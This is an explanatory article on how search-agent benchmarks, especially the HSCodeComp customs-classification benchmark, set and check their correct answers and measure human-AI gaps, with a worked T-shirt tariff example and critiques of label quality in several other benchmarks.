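# Benchmarks for search agents on expert questions: how correct answers, expert scores and human-AI gaps are measured

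## Search agents, multi-step questions and chains of rules

A search agent is a language model that looks things up, reads what it finds and uses software tools over several steps before it answers. Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions to which the makers already have the correct answers. Some benchmarks take questions from professional work such as law, finance or customs, and their makers publish a score for qualified people alongside the best agent's score. The difference is the human-AI gap. How much this gap means depends on how the makers settled the correct answers, whom they tested and under what conditions, and how they ran the agents.

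HSCodeComp, a benchmark of this kind, contains 632 products from a large online marketplace. For each one, the agent has to find the ten-digit code that an importer would report to US customs. Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *HSCODECOMP* that human experts scored 95.0%, while the best agent they tried, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 model of 2025, scored 46.8%. Customs classification is a narrow subject, but it is well suited to close study because the rules are public, official worked examples exist, and a reader with no training can follow how a single product is classified, from the first digit of its code to the last.

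### How a search agent works

The agent works in a loop. It receives a question and writes a search query. The software around the model, known as the agent framework, runs the query and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another query, calls a different tool or gives its answer. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches the framework's step limit. Because the text keeps everything the agent has found so far, an early misreading stays in it and can misdirect all the later queries.

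HSCodeComp gives agents a Google search and two retrieval tools, one for the text of the US tariff and one for past customs decisions. Lan and colleagues show the first steps of two GPT-5 agents, built in different frameworks, as they classify the same printed polyester T-shirt. The agent in SmolAgents, an open-source framework, first searched for the men's line among the codes for T-shirts of man-made fibers. It finished on 6109.90.1007, which is the gold label (the answer that the benchmark counts as correct). The agent in WebSailor, a framework that has the model reason at more length, first wrote down a complete code from memory, 6109.90.1050, and then searched for customs decisions to confirm it. It described this as the men's or boys' code, but the code is for women's T-shirts, and the agent kept it as its final answer. Lan and colleagues classify the error as overthinking. The cause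 could equally be a badly chosen query, since an agent that searches for support for a code it has already picked is likely to find some.

An item is a single benchmark question together with any material that comes with it. In some benchmarks an item is one sentence, but in HSCodeComp it is a seller's messy product record. One record, for a handheld game console, has a long title, a price of 831.55 yuan, a photograph, the marketplace's category path and twenty attributes. The attributes include the screen resolution and battery capacity, but also the number of games and a "measurement unit" of 100000015. The gold label is the code 9504904000. The record doesn't separate the details that matter for the code from those included to sell the console.

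### Fact chains and rule chains

Many questions take several steps, and the steps can depend on each other in different ways. Suppose someone asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. The agent finds the architect's name, Jørn Utzon, then searches for Utzon and finds Copenhagen. This is a fact chain, in which each fact supplies the search term for the next until the agent has identified a person, place or other entity. Harder versions give several obscure clues and ask for the one entity that fits them all. The search can be very long, but checking a candidate is usually much easier because each clue either fits or does not.

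In a rule chain, the agent applies a series of rules in order, and each result decides which rule applies next. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQS) about Tariff Classification, the Harmonized Tariff Schedule*, a guide for importers from the US International Trade Commission, which publishes the American tariff, gives the example of a kitchen paring knife with a ceramic blade. A search for "knives" returns more than 20 results, many of them under "knives with cutting blades", which fits the product. But a note at the beginning of the same chapter excludes articles with ceramic blades, so the knife belongs with ceramics, thirteen chapters earlier. The description doesn't mention this exclusion, so an agent that only compares the product with the description would settle on the wrong classification.

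This difference matters more than the number of steps. A correct answer to a fact chain is usually easy to confirm once found, but the only dependable way to check an answer to a rule chain is to go through the rules again, including any that might override the rule that seemed to apply.

Chains of facts and chains of rules can overlap. Before anyone can classify the knife, they have to find out what the blade is made of, which is a question of fact. A chain of facts can also include a rule, for instance when the answer depends on who counts as a country's first president. Most professional questions, including those about customs codes, mix facts and rules.

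### The digits of a customs code

The World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body, maintains a numbered catalogue of traded goods called the Harmonized System. According to the organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies base their tariffs on the catalogue, which covers over 98% of the goods in international trade. The organization amends it every five years, and the current edition is from 2022.

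The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the next two give the heading within the chapter, and two more give the subheading. The World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System* (2024) uses the example of wheat, which is heading 10.01, the first heading of Chapter 10 on cereals. These six digits are international, but each country adds its own digits after them, so an American importer may fail to find a Chinese supplier's code in the US tariff. A blender has the digits 8509.40 in both countries, but USITC gives the full number as 8509.40.0015 in the United States and 8509.40.9000 in China.

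The United States adds four digits. The seventh and eighth are part of the legal text, and the rate of duty attaches to the eight-digit line. The ninth and tenth exist for trade statistics. Importers have to report them, but every ten-digit code under one eight-digit line carries the same duty. USITC's *About Harmonized Tariff Schedule (HTS)* describes the ten-digit categories as "non-legal". An agent that gets the first eight digits right and the last two wrong has therefore found the right duty rate, but it gets no credit on HSCodeComp's main measure, which accepts only a match on all ten digits.

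The table lists the levels, and its last column shows where the T-shirt falls at each one. The counts come from USITC's *The 2026 Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (HTS) Item Count* (2026) and leave out two special American chapters at the end of the schedule.

| Digits | Name of the level | Who sets it | Entries in the US tariff | The T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chapter | World Customs Organization | 96 | 61, knitted or crocheted clothing |
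| 4 | Heading | World Customs Organization | 1,228 | 6109, T-shirts, singlets and similar garments |
| 6 | Subheading | World Customs Organization | 5,612 | 6109.90, of textiles other than cotton |
| 8 | US rate line | United States | 11,414 | 6109.90.10, of man-made fibers |
| 10 | Statistical number | United States | 19,738 | 6109.90.1007, men's |

Few products appear in the tariff under their everyday names. A phone charger, for example, is listed as a "static converter for telecommunication devices". Most headings also end in a subheading called "Other", which a classifier can choose only after ruling out every named subheading at the same level.

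USITC illustrates such a case with a purebred dog imported for breeding. A keyword search for "purebred" leads to 0101.10, "purebred breeding animals", but that line falls under heading 0101, which covers only live horses, asses, mules and hinnies. Headings 0102 to 0105 don't mention dogs either, so the dog belongs under heading 0106, other live animals, and then under mammals. Its classification is 0106.19.91 for the duty and 0106.19.9120 for the customs form. USITC advises choosing the four-digit heading first and then looking only at the lines beneath it, because a search that starts under the wrong heading cannot reach the right code.

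This is awkward for a search agent. It most readily uses keyword search, which returns a line from the middle of the tree, and the meaning of that line depends on the lines above it.

### The six rules of interpretation

The Harmonized System comes with six General Rules for choosing among headings. The full text is in Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff 2023* (2023), and the United States applies the same six with small differences of wording. In plainer language they amount to this:

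1. Go by the wording of the headings and by the notes to the sections and chapters. The titles of sections and chapters are signposts with no legal force. Use the later rules only where the headings and notes do not require something else.
2. (a) Treat an unfinished article as the finished one if it already has the finished article's essential character, and treat an article in pieces as if someone had put it together. (b) Read a heading for a material as covering mixtures of that material with others. If the goods consist of more than one material, go to Rule 3.
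3. If two or more headings seem to fit, (a) prefer the most specific description. If that does not settle it, (b) classify mixtures, composite goods and retail sets by the material or component that gives them their essential character. If that fails too, (c) take the heading that comes last in numerical order.
4. Put goods that fit nowhere with the goods they most resemble.
5. (a) Classify a fitted, long-lasting case, such as one for a camera or a violin, with the article it comes with. (b) Do the same with ordinary packaging, although this is not binding for packaging that is clearly suitable for repeated use.
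6. Once the heading is fixed, choose the subheading by the same method, and compare only subheadings at the same level.

Rules 1 to 4 form a sequence of fallbacks. Rule 5 is separate and covers cases and packaging. Rule 6 repeats the whole procedure at each lower level of the tree. Rule 3 requires most of the judgment, because competent people can disagree about what counts as "most specific" or "essential character".

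Rule 1 can still take a good deal of work on its own, because a note elsewhere in the tariff can rule out a heading that fits the goods. The supporting material for HSCodeComp, by Lan and colleagues, includes a May 2003 letter in which US customs officials answered a question about gear boxes for a turbine. The importer wanted to enter them as turbine parts, under heading 8411, and the officials agreed that they might well be turbine parts. But a note to that section of the tariff requires any part named in another heading of the chapter to be classified under that heading. Heading 8483 names gear boxes, so the officials classified them under 8483.40.5010, with a duty of 2.5%.

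HSCodeComp's experts wrote their own paraphrase of the six rules and used it to choose the gold labels. It differs from the official text in at least two places. The first concerns articles with an added second material, such as a plastic cup on a metal base. The paraphrase classifies such an article by its original material as long as the article keeps its character, whereas the official Rule 2(b) requires all goods of mixed material to be classified under Rule 3. The cup would probably get the same classification either way, but a product that relies mainly on the added material for its function might not. The paraphrase also classifies reusable containers separately by default. The international rule is not binding on this point, and the Canada Border Services Agency needs an additional national rule to make separate classification compulsory in Canada.

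### One T-shirt from heading to last digit

The T-shirt is the ordinary case, in which the rules lead to one answer without much argument. Its record lists the material as polyester, the construction as "knit", the collar as round and the sleeves as short. The marketplace files it under men's clothing > tops and tees > T-shirts.

The tariff's textile section has one chapter for knitted or crocheted clothing and another for clothing made of woven cloth. A note in Chapter 61, already present in USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (2000)* (2000), limits that chapter to knitted or crocheted articles, so the first decision is whether the shirt is knitted. The seller entered "knit" for how the fabric was made, but another field gives the fabric type as broadcloth, which is woven. T-shirts are normally knitted, which fits the "knit" entry, so Chapter 61 is the sensible reading.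 Within that chapter, heading 6109 covers T-shirts by name, so Rule 1 is enough to classify the shirt this far.

The next step is to choose a subheading under Rule 6. The heading divides into cotton (6109.10) and other textile materials (6109.90), and polyester goes under the latter. Within 6109.90, the US tariff schedule has a separate line for man-made fibers, 6109.90.10. The tariff-data site Treayo lists a duty of 32% for T-shirts of man-made fibers and 16.5% for cotton ones, so an agent that mistook the shirt for cotton would understate the duty by nearly half.

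The last two digits depend on who the shirt is for. Treayo's list has men's at 07, boys' at 09 and women's at 50, all with the same 32% duty. It also has a line ending in 13 with the same text as the line ending in 07, "Men's (638)", so the reader has to check which group of garments each line falls under. Wove's *Men's (638)*, a page from a vendor of tariff data, places men's polyester T-shirts under 07, which makes the full code 6109.90.1007. Rules 2 to 5 are not needed because the shirt is finished, consists of one material, fits a heading by name and raises no question of packaging.

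The product title begins "Men's and Women's", but the gender field reads "Men". A note to Chapter 61, as worded in the Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff* (2026), puts garments that cannot be identified as men's or women's in the headings for women's or girls' garments. Heading 6109 covers both sexes, so the note does not strictly apply to the choice between 07 and 50, though a classifier who thought the shirt was unisex might follow it by analogy. Because the gender field and the category path both indicate men, 07 is the better answer. WebSailor's answer, 6109.90.1050, matches the code the analogy would give, but only by accident, because its first step had listed that code as a men's code.

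### The task as HSCodeComp defines it

Lan and colleagues state the task as a function,

f : (X, R, K) → Y,

which takes a product record, a body of rules and some supporting knowledge, and returns one code. A record x in X is a tuple (t, A, c, i, p, u): the title, the attributes as pairs of names and values, the marketplace category, the image, the price and the currency. R contains the tariff itself, with its notes, and the experts' version of the six rules. For the tariff they use eWTP, a trade platform that reproduces the US schedule. K is the Customs Rulings Online Search System, or CROSS, a public database of letters like the one about the gear boxes. Y is the set of ten-digit codes that form a valid path down the tariff tree. The gold label for each record is a code on which two experts agreed independently or which a senior expert chose between them.

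The supporting knowledge is extensive, and some of it is no longer valid. Lan and colleagues show a sample search of CROSS for "gear box" that returns 556 entries. The database also keeps decisions that customs has since revoked, so an agent that finds a close precedent must check that it is still in force.

The first version of the benchmark, by Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) and also titled *HSCODECOMP*, defined the function as f : X → Y. It described the rules and the database as resources an agent would need, but left them out of the definition, and each record included the address of the product's web page. The later formula includes the rules among the inputs, like the text of a statute in a law exam, which is a stronger claim about what the benchmark measures. The test runs do not fully match this formula, because Lan and colleagues left the experts' version of the six rules out of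 the default set-up after agents scored slightly worse overall with it. In the main results, agents could look up the tariff and past decisions, but they mostly relied on what the model had learned in training to decide the order in which to apply the six rules.

### Three levels of knowledge

Lan and colleagues sort benchmarks into three levels by type of data. Level 1 is open-domain data, mostly web pages. Two of their examples are GAIA, Mialon and colleagues' 2023 set of questions for general AI assistants, and BrowseComp, in which Wei and colleagues (2025) test browsing agents on facts that are hard to find online. Level 2 is structured data, such as databases and knowledge graphs, and includes FinSearchComp, a benchmark of financial search and reasoning by Hu and colleagues (2025). Level 3, the highest, is hierarchical rule data, which consists of expert-written rules with vague boundaries,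 exceptions and cross-references. The only benchmark they place at this level is their own, HSCodeComp.

Their diagram shows complexity and the demands on the agent rising from one level to the next. This ordering has some merit, because an agent that classifies a product has to search and look up entries in a table as well as apply rules, so Level 3 work includes work of the lower levels. This is explicit in the 2026 version but not in the 2025 version.

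But a task with more ingredients is not necessarily harder. Classifying wheat under heading 10.01 takes hardly any thought, while the writer of a Level 1 question can make its clues as obscure as they like. To show that the levels form a scale of difficulty, someone would have to run the same agents on all three and control for other sources of difficulty, such as how well hidden the information is. Lan and colleagues do not attempt this, and comparing raw scores from different benchmarks is no substitute, because each benchmark's makers decide how hard their items are.

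Some of the HSCodeComp paper's results also suggest that the benchmark mixes levels. GPT-5 without tools got 183 products right, and GPT-5 in SmolAgents, using only text, got 270. The paper attributes 56 of the additional correct answers to a drop in outdated and invented codes. Checking whether a code exists in the current tariff is a lookup in a structured table, which is Level 2 work by the paper's definition. An agent can therefore improve its score considerably on a Level 3 benchmark without getting better at applying rules.

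When they took the tariff text away from SmolAgents, accuracy fell from 46.83% to 36.73%, and they conclude from this that the task centers on rules, not retrieval. The drop shows that agents need the tariff text, but it doesn't separate finding the right passage from applying it correctly, because an agent without the text can do neither.

The border between Levels 2 and 3 is not firm either. Lan and colleagues give law as a leading example of a field that relies on hierarchical rules, but they list LegalAgentBench, a benchmark for legal agents, under Level 2. That makes sense if the levels classify benchmarks by the form of their knowledge (pages, tables or rules). On that reading, the levels differ in kind, so a low score at Level 3 is not evidence that an agent has mastered Levels 1 and 2.

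## What makes an answer the correct one

A gold label, such as 6109.90.1007 for the polyester T-shirt, can count as correct because it is true, because an authority such as a customs office or a court decided it, or because qualified people agree on it. In customs, a label is true if it follows from what the product actually is and from the rules in force.

The three usually match, but they can differ even for a T-shirt. If the seller made a mistake and the shirt is really knitted cotton, its true code begins with 6109.10, the subheading for cotton, but experts who see only the seller's record would still agree on 6109.90.1007. An importer might also have asked customs about this shirt, and the official who replied might have taken the word "broadcloth" at face value and put the shirt in the chapter for woven clothing. The importer would then have to use that code until customs changed its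 decision, even though the shirt isn't woven.

The code an agent should return depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The experts' code is right if the task is to classify the record as the seller wrote it, but the official's code is right if the task is to predict what the importer must declare. A label error is a gold label that is wrong by the benchmark's stated standard, so without a stated standard, nobody can say for certain which labels are errors.

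Other classification tasks share the problem seen in customs, where a ceramic paring knife fits a description but belongs elsewhere. Wang, Tan and Chen (2026) point out in *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* that the correct label in export control and similar tasks also depends on boundaries, thresholds, definitions and exclusions written into the rules.

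### Questions written backwards from a fact

Wei and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in BrowseComp, their set of hard browsing questions, by starting from the answer. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) explains that a question writer first picked a person, place or thing and then chose several of its properties that together should fit nothing else. The question lists these properties, and the answer is the person, place or thing they describe. In one example, the answer is a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor born in Tennessee, another who was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than thirty years.

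The writers then made sure the answer was hard to find. According to the summary in *LakeQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions over a very large document collection, they tried up to five simple searches to see whether the answer came up and confirmed that leading models of the time failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. Their finished benchmark has 1,266 questions.

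An answer of this kind is easy to check, because anyone who has a candidate needs only one check per clue and can ignore the rest of the web. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this to improve agents by having a model split the question into its separate conditions and look for evidence on each. On xbench-DeepSearch, another set of search questions, GPT-5-mini found the right answer in 45.0% of single attempts. When at least one of four attempts was right, the method picked a right one 80.3% of the time. Comparing the two figures slightly overstates the benefit of checking, since in some cases several of the four attempts were right and even a random choice would have done well.

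The check has to cover every clue, because wrong answers can fit most of them. Zhao and colleagues looked at five wrong candidate answers from each of two models. GPT-5-mini marked 43% of the clues as satisfied for its own wrong answers, and Gemini-3-flash marked 81% as satisfied for its own.

Uniqueness is much harder to establish. The writer knows that the intended answer satisfies all the clues, but showing that nothing else does would require finding a clue that rules out each of the other possible answers. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 series meet the condition about the decade, and each of the four remaining clues fits one series in ten, independently of the others. The expected number of accidental matches is 1,000 × (1/10)⁴ = 0.1. About one question in ten written this way would then have a second correct answer, even though the four clues together fit only one series in ten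 thousand.

Making questions difficult makes this worse. If a fact is too obscure to find in a ten-minute search, another valid answer may be just as obscure, so the writer's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. A question whose labeled answer is wrong also passes the difficulty tests easily, because no careful person or model will return the answer the writer expects.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) went back over the questions to attach evidence to them. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. The model produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because at least one cited page failed to download. Human annotators then examined the remaining 1,005. They had to mark the passage that supported each clue, and where evidence was missing, they searched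 for at least 20 more minutes before giving up. They passed 830 questions and failed 175 (17%).

Most of those failures don't prove that the label was wrong, because pages disappear and annotators can miss evidence. But not all of the 830 that passed are sound, because the annotators mainly confirmed that the given answer fitted, which is the easy part of checking it. Zhao and colleagues applied their method to 200 of the 830, reviewed the flagged cases by hand, and found 10 errors.

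Some of these were false clues. One question described the writer of an article about *The Little Mermaid* as the winner of an architecture medal, but the medallist was a different person with the same name. Others were correct answers missing from the answer key. A question about an esports player asked which team he had previously played for and accepted only Jin Air Green Wings, although he had also played for two other teams. An agent that correctly answered "Ever8 Winners" would have scored zero. The 5% rate is probably too low, because the method can flag a missing answer only if the model happens to produce it.

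In *CMASS* (2026), a suite of search tasks for agents, the auditor must rule out each plausible rival answer with a documented fact showing which condition it fails. Failing to find details about a rival counts neither for nor against it. For questions that ask for a complete list, the auditor can rely on a document that gives the whole list or its size, or on a fixed set of candidates small enough to check one by one. Where neither exists, the auditor accepts a recorded search that finds nothing more, though *CMASS* acknowledges that this doesn't prove the list is complete.

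### Experts who judge each case

HSCodeComp's two experts and their senior colleague have to work out the customs code for each product, because a code can't be checked against a few clues. The experts first looked for official decisions, but Lan and colleagues report that a related case was "very rare", so the labels rest almost entirely on agreement among experts.

Such agreement is good evidence that a label is correct when the experts' mistakes have separate causes. If two experts each get one product in ten wrong for unrelated reasons, they will both be wrong on only one in a hundred, and even then they may choose different codes. If their mistakes share a cause, such as a seller's misleading description or a faulty guide, they can both be wrong on one product in ten and choose the same wrong code every time. HSCodeComp's experts all worked from the same paraphrase of the six rules,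 so where it departs from the official text in a way that affects a code, two experts can agree on a label that the tariff doesn't support.

Benchmarks with expert labels also leave out the cases that experts can't settle. Lan and colleagues removed a product if the senior expert found neither proposed code valid. This is sensible, since a benchmark needs an answer to score against, but the remaining products are somewhat easier to classify than those in the marketplace as a whole.

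### Official rulings

Customs also has an authority that decides the correct answer. An American importer who is unsure how to classify a product can ask US customs for a legally binding ruling before the goods arrive. Yuvraj and Devarakonda, in *ATLAS*, used these rulings as gold labels. They downloaded 18,731 of them, covering 2,992 ten-digit codes, from the public database CROSS. They describe their focus as semiconductors, but the largest groups include machinery, with 3,566 rulings, and knitted clothing, with 3,445. They used most of the rulings to train their own model and 200 as the test set.

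These labels have a legal force that no panel of experts can match. An importer has to follow a ruling even if a private classifier disagrees with it. But each ruling covers the particular goods described at length in the original letter, and Yuvraj and Devarakonda had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reduce each letter to a short product description, an explanation and a code. No customs official has ruled on the shortened descriptions. If the model had left out that the paring knife's blade was ceramic, the code would still be binding for the knife, but nobody could derive it from the test item.

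An earlier and smaller test shows how far official and professional answers can differ. Judy (2024), in *Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models*, drew 100 rulings at random from 215,474 and used GPT-4o to extract the descriptions and codes. This gave 103 items because some rulings covered more than one product. In one of the services tested, Avalara's, licensed professionals classify goods by hand with some help from AI. Their codes matched the official ones on all ten digits for 82 of the 103 items, and at chapter level for 100.

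The professionals and the officials nearly always agreed on the chapter but disagreed on about a fifth of the full codes. Some of the difference may come from details that GPT-4o left out, and a single service is a small sample of the profession. Still, it is unsafe to assume that a ten-digit label from a ruling is interchangeable with one from an expert panel.

A test built from rulings also probably contains a larger share of borderline products than ordinary imports do, because importers have little reason to request a ruling on a product whose code is obvious. Yuvraj and Devarakonda suggest that codes with many rulings cover ambiguous or heavily traded categories.

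In the 2025 version of their paper, Lan and colleagues raise another objection to such datasets. They write that earlier customs benchmarks drew on public rulings and therefore suffer from leakage, which means that an agent can get benchmark answers from its training data or its searches. Training data drawn from much of the public web may well include the letters in CROSS, so a model could produce a correct code from memory.

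The concern is reasonable, but they don't measure it, and the scores on ATLAS don't look like the result of memorized answers. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode got 25.0% of the ten-digit codes right on ATLAS. Without tools, it got about 29% on HSCodeComp, whose products do not come from rulings. The items differ too much for a close comparison, and a model may have read a ruling letter without retaining the code. But if GPT-5 had memorized CROSS, its ATLAS score should have been far higher.

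The greater danger with search agents is that they can look up the ruling letter during the test. Tarifflo had the best result in Judy's comparison, 91 of 103. It cites customs rulings in its explanations, and it comes from the company where Judy has his contact address. A benchmark made from rulings has to block its agents from using CROSS, even though CROSS is a standard reference in the profession. HSCodeComp can let agents use the database because its products seldom have a matching case there.

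The rulings remain correct labels even if models have read them, because a ruling still binds the importer. But leakage makes a correct answer weaker evidence that a model can classify goods, and the makers of a customs benchmark have to weigh that loss against the authority the rulings provide.

### Answers taken from published expert work

Expert answers can also come from work that experts have already published. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built *TaxoBench* to test whether agents could gather the research on a topic and sort it into categories as a specialist would. They collected 72 survey articles about language models, cited 354.5 times on average, each with a diagram that divides its field into a tree of topics. Annotators with doctoral-level training copied the diagrams, read the cited papers and placed 3,815 of them in the categories. The surveys' reference lists and trees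 served as the correct answers.

These labels have the advantage that the specialists did not write them for a test, and that other researchers found the surveys useful enough to cite. But a survey is one team's view of its field. Nobody claims its tree is the only good one, and its reference list reflects the team's taste and the space available. The best agent in the main test found only 20.92% of the papers the surveys cited, but a relevant paper that a survey's writers overlooked would count against the agent just as an irrelevant one would.

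To see how much of the tree was a matter of choice, Zhang and colleagues had two people build their own for ten of the surveys from the same papers. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index. This measure takes every pair of papers, counts how often two groupings agree on whether the pair belongs together, and corrects for luck:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

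Identical groupings score 100% and random ones about zero. The two people, who worked carefully and independently, scored only 22.92% against each other, while models scored 35.76% against the published surveys. A model's score of 36% therefore can't mean that it got the other 64% wrong.

A second measure, which compares the category names on the path from the top of the tree down to each paper, gives a different result. The two people scored 53.91% against the published trees and 50.56% against each other. The models scored 28.21%, barely more than the 27.49% for a tree with no organization. The published trees evidently reflect something about how people name and layer a field that the models' trees lack. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate measures of agreement with the expert tree from measures of what the agents can do, such as how many cited papers they find. This distinction is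 useful for any benchmark whose labels record a choice.

Agents can also easily come across published answers by accident. In 119 of 504 runs, they retrieved the survey that the gold labels came from. The survey's title did not count as a hit, but the agents could have copied its reference list.

### Answers generated by a model

All the methods so far need people, which makes them expensive. In *DeepResearch-9K*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) used models to produce 9,000 questions, for 200 dollars in search fees and about 8,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. They took 3,000 questions from older collections and had the DeepSeek-V3 model pick out people, places and dates. A model then linked these to other entities. For the hardest of the three levels, it built a chain of five or six entities, took the last entity as the answer, and wrote a paragraph that replaced every name with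 an indirect description.

The result resembles a BrowseComp question, but no human writer knew the starting fact. Wu and colleagues automatically checked the format and construction rules, such as a ban on any single source covering more than two consecutive links. They don't report having a person check that the links are true. They call the answers "verifiable", but they verify them with a model judge, a language model that compares an agent's answer with the gold label. This comparison can show that the two differ, but not which is wrong.

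The published sample question contains a false clue. The question leads from Moses to Mount Sinai, to the monastery at its foot, and to an ancient Bible manuscript that a European scholar took away in the nineteenth century. It then asks for a library that holds part of the manuscript, in a city "once divided during the Cold War". The gold label is Leipzig University Library. That library does hold leaves of the manuscript, but the divided city was Berlin, and Leipzig lay entirely within East Germany. In the recorded search, the agent found Leipzig, noted that it had been in East Germany, and decided that this was close enough. An agent that took the clue literally would have rejected the labeled answer.

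One bad sample isn't enough to estimate the error rate across 9,000 questions, but the way Wu and colleagues selected their hardest items would concentrate any wrong labels among those items. They ran an agent called Tongyi-DeepResearch on the whole set and put the 3,974 questions it missed into a subset named DeepResearch-Hard. An agent can miss a question because the question is difficult or because the label is wrong. If 5% of all the labels were wrong and the agent missed every one of those questions, those 450 questions would make up about 11% of the hard subset.

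Their final test uses 1,774 questions from this subset, and the best model they trained got 22.50% of them right. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the research. Some of the shortfall could equally come from labels that no careful researcher would give, and only checking the facts by hand could distinguish the two causes.

### Answers computed by a program

When a program can process both the facts and the rules, it can provide a firmer guarantee that an answer is correct. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on a company's generated records, which are spread across simulated versions of ordinary business software. Each question comes with code that calculates the answer from those records. This avoids annotator errors, and the code recalculates the answer if the records change.

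Even here a correct answer may be unfair to the agent, because the program reads the underlying data directly, while the agent has to use the simulated software, which may not show everything. A separate audit therefore retrieves each fact through the same tools the agent uses and compares it with the stored answer. The audit found defects, and it rejects the affected questions before they can affect an agent's score. Twelve questions require the agent to use several systems. For two of them, the necessary information does not exist anywhere, and the correct response is to say so.

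An agent must also be able to reach answers that come from human labels. HSCodeComp's experts consulted each product's web page, but Lan and colleagues removed the page addresses and images from the dataset they released in 2025. If a material was visible only in a photograph, the product's label may be correct even though it doesn't follow from the information an agent receives.

Taxes and duties are well suited to programs because much of the work is arithmetic. With a tax of 10% on the first 10,000 dollars of income and 20% on the rest, someone with 25,000 dollars owes 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 dollars. The calculation is indisputable once the income is known, but people may disagree about whether a particular payment counts as income, and a programmer who writes the rule into code has to choose an interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, every answer that depends on it will be wrong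 in the same way.

In customs, too, programs are most dependable for the parts of a rule chain that need the least judgment. At the duty rates given earlier for the T-shirt, a program can calculate that the duty on a 1,000-dollar shipment is 320 dollars if the shirts are of man-made fiber and 165 dollars if they are cotton. It can also apply a threshold such as a minimum percentage by weight. But it cannot calculate which component gives a product its "essential character" unless someone first replaces that phrase with a formula, which would substitute the programmer's rule for the tariff's.

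### Answers that expire

A correct label can become wrong by the time an agent is tested. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question that asks how many publications an author has, with "7" as the gold label and the author's own web page as the evidence. The label becomes wrong when the author publishes again. BrowseComp-Plus reduces this problem by confining agents to a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so the evidence doesn't change after the answers are set. The auditors in *CMASS* mark an outdated answer for repair rather than reinterpret the question to make the answer correct.

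In TaxoBench, agents search a web that includes papers newer than the surveys, but the gold lists contain only papers from before each survey's publication date. Zhang and colleagues calculate precision, the share of an agent's papers that are on the list, over everything the agent returns, so finding an important newer paper lowers the agent's precision.

A customs label can expire when customs revokes a ruling or when a tariff revision deletes, splits or rewords a code. Judy guarded against deleted codes by searching CROSS only for codes in the latest revision, but this doesn't catch a code that kept its number while its scope changed. Lan and colleagues treat outdated codes as a problem for the agents, and count giving an "outdated" code, one that was valid before the rules changed, as a type of error.

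Whether a code is outdated depends on the label's reference date, which HSCodeComp gives as 30 June 2025 in one place and 30 June 2024 in another. One of these may be a misprint. But if a code was removed from the tariff between the two dates, an agent's answer giving that code would be correct by the earlier date and outdated by the later one.

The uncertainty about the date should affect only the last four digits of each code, which the United States adds. The first six come from the Harmonized System, whose 2022 edition was in force on both dates. The best agent got the first six digits right for 62.38% of the 632 products and all ten right for 46.83%, so a confusion of dates could explain its errors on at most about 98 products. Most of those errors are probably ordinary mistakes, since many American codes don't change in a given year. Anyone with the dataset could narrow the question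 further by looking up the gold labels in the tariff as it stood on each date, because a label that existed on only one of them would show which revision the experts had used.

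## How gold labels are checked

Benchmark makers check gold labels to find out how often annotators missed the correct answer. They usually have two or more people label the same item independently. HSCodeComp's makers did this for every product while building the set, and later repeated a tenth of the labeling.

### From product page to gold label

Lan and colleagues used 26 specialists in customs classification, who had more than five years' experience on average and earned about $34.60 an hour. They describe these experts as able to classify goods across the whole tariff. Two experts worked on each product, in six steps:

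1. Open the product's web page and gather the information on it.
2. Extract the product's main features.
3. Search CROSS, the public database of US customs rulings, for a related case. If there is one, look up its code on eWTP, the platform that reproduces the US tariff, and revise it where necessary. If not, change the search terms or go back to the features.
4. If there is still no related case, apply the experts' own version of the six rules of interpretation, in order, and choose a code.
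5. Confirm on eWTP that the code exists.
6. Compare the two experts' codes. If they match, the code becomes the gold label. If they differ, a senior tariff expert chooses between them or discards the product.

Nearly all the codes came from step 4 because related cases were so rare. Step 5 catches only invented or deleted codes, so it would accept the code for a women's T-shirt on a men's T-shirt. Only the comparison in step 6 can catch a wrong choice between two real codes, and it works only if the experts reach their codes separately.

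Lan and colleagues write that the two experts annotated each product independently. But they also write that "two experts" gathered the information from the page in step 1, which could mean that the pair shared their notes. If shared notes described the polyester T-shirt's fabric as broadcloth, both experts would start in the chapter for woven clothing, and their codes might well match.

The filter against near-duplicates raises a similar doubt. It dropped any product that had the same marketplace category and ten-digit code as one already in the set. In the 2025 version of the paper, Lan and colleagues call this a pre-processing step, so the products may have had provisional codes before the experts started. They don't explain where such codes came from or whether the experts could see them. If the experts saw plausible codes first, they would agree with each other more often than if they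 had started without any.

The two versions of the paper also give different grounds for discarding a product. The 2025 version discards it if neither expert's code is valid, and the 2026 version does so if the experts reach no consensus. If both codes were defensible, the product would be kept under the 2025 wording, with whichever code the senior expert preferred, but might be discarded under the 2026 wording.

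After the set was complete, another senior expert, who had not worked on the original labels, re-annotated a random 10% of it. This expert disagreed with the gold label on 2% of the products.

### Two missing numbers

Lan and colleagues don't report how often the first two experts agreed, or how many products they discarded.

The first-pass agreement rate would show how many gold labels were contested. Two experts support every label, but where the senior expert picked the label, a third expert had chosen a different code. If the pairs agreed on 95% of the products, about 30 of the 632 labels were contested, compared with about 250 if they agreed on 60%.

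A low rate of agreement between HSCodeComp's experts would not be surprising. In Judy's test on official rulings, a service staffed by licensed professionals matched customs on all ten digits for about 80% of the items. If HSCodeComp's experts agreed about that often, the senior expert had to settle roughly one product in five. Readers would want to know this before treating all 632 labels as equally reliable.

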